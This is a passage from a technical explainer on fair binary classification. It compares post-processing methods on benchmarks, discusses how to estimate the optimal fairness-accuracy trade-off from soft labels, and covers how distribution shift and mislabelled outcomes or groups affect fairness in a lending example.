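Two other post-processors did worse on fairness. Shift inference, which treats bias as a change in the distribution of labels and groups, left gaps of 0.08 to 0.16. The reject option classifier, the deterministic method mentioned above, did well except with k-nearest neighbours.

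Theory does not easily explain the lead over Hardt and colleagues' method. With continuous scores, both methods can represent the best rule, which sets one threshold per group, so a difference of three or four points probably reflects the implementation or the inputs more than the limits of the methods.

Differences in implementation may also explain the conflicting results for the unconstrained method. In 2022, Zeng and colleagues ran the 2020 version on Adult and got an accuracy of 84.8% and a fairness gap of 0.110, compared with 83.2% and 0.003 for FairBayes. A converged run on fresh data should have a small gap whatever score it uses, so the gap of 0.110 suggests an unfinished optimisation, reused data or a different fairness target.

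### Why a benchmark can't confirm consistency

On a benchmark, η is unknown, so the fair optimum is also unknown, and the error of a fair rule is only an upper bound on it. The random forest has an error of 15.6% and a gap of 0.01 on Adult, so the optimum for nearly exact parity is probably about 15.6% or lower, and it could be 15% or 10%.

The dataset also has a fixed size. A lender can train on larger and larger subsets and watch the error fall, but the curve stops at the full dataset, and many different limits fit the observed part.

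A benchmark can show that a method is not yet optimal by including another that is equally fair and clearly more accurate. *Fair Classification with Efficient and Post-hoc Controllable Fairness-Accuracy Trade-off* (June 2026) showed this for FairBayes. Its method, Guidance to Fairest-Boundary (GFB), first learns a transformation of the features that moves scores towards the thresholds for exact parity, then runs the same threshold search as FairBayes. The comparison also includes YOTO, a single model that takes the desired trade-off as an input, and EPO and FairBiNN, which need retraining for each trade-off.

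The paper summarises each method's trade-off curve by hypervolume, the area that the curve covers measured from the worst corner, with low accuracy and high disparity. Higher is better, and the figures are averages over five runs:

| Dataset | FairBayes | GFB | YOTO | EPO | FairBiNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA (photographs) | 0.73 | 0.82 | 0.61 | 0.77 | 0.69 |
| UTKFace (photographs) | 0.82 | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.89 |
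| Adult | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.72 | 0.76 |
| COMPAS | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.64 | 0.82 | 0.84 |

GFB beat FairBayes on every dataset, though on Adult the difference was smaller than the standard deviation between runs. On a second measure, which penalises a method for the poor points on its curve, FairBayes came second to GFB on all four datasets, narrowly ahead of YOTO on UTKFace.

These results don't contradict the theory. Any rule based on transformed features is also a rule based on the original ones, so a transformation can't lower the fair optimum. A threshold search on the true η reaches that optimum when there are no ties. GFB's lead therefore implies that FairBayes's scores still differed noticeably from η at these sample sizes.

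### Estimating the fair optimum from soft labels

In November 2026, Sharma and colleagues proposed a way to estimate the missing benchmark. It needs each person's group and a soft label c, which is the person's η instead of a recorded 0 or 1, but no features and no classifier. Under demographic parity the method works as follows:

1. Split the people into two samples, and use the first to estimate each group's share, p̂_a.
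2. Choose a multiplier t and compute the thresholds 1/2 + t/(2p̂₁) and 1/2 − t/(2p̂₀), cut off at 0 and 1.
3. In the second sample, approve everyone whose soft label reaches their group's threshold. The difference between the groups' approval rates estimates the disparity. The average soft label, plus the average of (1 − 2c) over everyone with refused people counted as 0, estimates the error.
4. Repeat for other values of t. The pairs of disparity and error trace out the best possible trade-off.

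Sharma and colleagues prove that, for any fixed t, the estimated thresholds, error and disparity converge in probability to their true values as both samples grow. They assume that the soft labels are exact and that η has a bounded density within each group, which excludes atoms. The result also has a version for equal opportunity, with the corresponding thresholds.

The guarantee for a fixed t doesn't cover the algorithm as run, which chooses t by bisection on the estimated disparity. The paper notes that choosing t from a fixed grid would solve this, and that there may be a bound that holds for all t at once. Under demographic parity, the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality gives such a bound. The printed bisection step also moves the wrong end of the interval. When the disparity favors group 1 and is still too large, t has to rise, but the pseudocode lowers the upper limit.

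Small groups need far more data. Suppose t is 0.02 and the lender wants a threshold within 0.01 of its true value with 95% confidence. The theorem's condition requires about 140 people if the group is half the population, and 1.4 million if it is 5%. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, and a normal approximation gives about 29,000 for the 5% group. By either method, the required number rises steeply as the group's share falls, because computing the threshold involves dividing by that share.

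The larger problem is that exact soft labels hardly exist outside simulations. For one test, Sharma and colleagues used CIFAR-10H, a set of images that each have about 50 human labels, and took the average of those labels as the soft label. Averaging votes makes the estimated Bayes error too low. For an image with η = 1/2, the share of 50 votes typically differs from 1/2 by 0.056, so the image adds about 0.444 to the estimate when it should add 0.5. Adding images doesn't remove this bias, which shrinks only with more votes per image. No fairness dataset comes with soft labels, so the test also had to treat one division of the images, such as animals and artefacts, as the label and another as the group.

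The experiment on Adult used scores from a logistic regression, so the estimated error depends on how those scores are wrong. In the worked example, a score equal to the group's base rate would give an estimated error of 45%, far above the true optimum, and hard labels of 0 and 1 would give an estimate of 0.

The estimated curve lay below those of all the fair classifiers tested on simulated data, CIFAR-10H and Adult. Another method, MIFPO, often gave a lower curve under demographic parity, but it optimises a different lower bound. A correct estimate should lie below the curve of every real classifier, but an estimate that is too low would as well. Only the simulation, where η is known, therefore properly tests the method.

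### When the data differ from the population

If the training records, the threshold sample and future applicants don't all come from the same population, a consistent method converges to the best fair rule for the wrong population.

Suppose the lender in the worked example uses thresholds of 5/9 for group 1 and 4/9 for group 0, and group 0's circumstances then worsen so that its η is uniform on [0, 0.6]. The rule still approves 44% of group 1 but only 26% of group 0. If the score is still accurate for new applicants, the lender can restore parity by using an unlabelled sample of them to reset the thresholds to 0.625 for group 1 and 0.375 for group 0. A change in the groups' sizes does less harm. If group 1 instead grows to 90% of applicants, the old thresholds still satisfy parity, and the error is only 0.2 percentage points above the new optimum.

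Alabdulmohsin and Lucic deliberately made the training data differ from the test data. In a dataset of 30,000 credit card records, they kept every training record whose label matched its code for sex, dropped each other training record with probability 1/2, and left the test data unchanged. This doubles the odds of label 1 in the group coded 1 and halves them in the group coded 0, so a threshold of 1/2 on the resulting score corresponds to a threshold on the true η of 1/3 in the first group and 2/3 in the second. Enforcing parity moved these thresholds back towards 1/2 and raised accuracy for all four models, for example from 80.6% to 81.7% for logistic regression. A fairness constraint can't improve on the accuracy of the Bayes classifier for the test population, so a rise in accuracy is a sign that the score was wrong for that population.

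A version of this problem arises in lending without anyone introducing it deliberately, because a lender learns whether people repay only if it approved them. If past policy approved nobody with certain features, the labelled sample contains no such people, however large it is, and the L1 error for them need not shrink.

Wrong labels can make a rule unfair, and a test set with the same errors won't reveal it. Suppose the lender randomly records one in five group 0 defaulters as having repaid, and enforces equal opportunity. Both groups then have a true positive rate of 72% in its records, but among people who would actually repay, the rate is 72% in group 1 and 81% in group 0. The opposite mistake, randomly recording some repayers as defaulters, can reduce accuracy but leaves equal opportunity intact, because the people still recorded as repayers are a random sample of all repayers in the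 group.

Wrong group records have a similar effect. Suppose the lender in the worked example records one person in ten under the wrong group, and η depends on the features alone. A post-processor that equalises approval rates between the recorded groups uses thresholds of 0.544 and 0.456. Both recorded groups then have an approval rate of 44.2%, but the rates for the true groups are 46.4% for group 1 and 41.9% for group 0. More data with the same errors does not remove this gap, and the lender can detect it only with a sample of people whose group it has verified.
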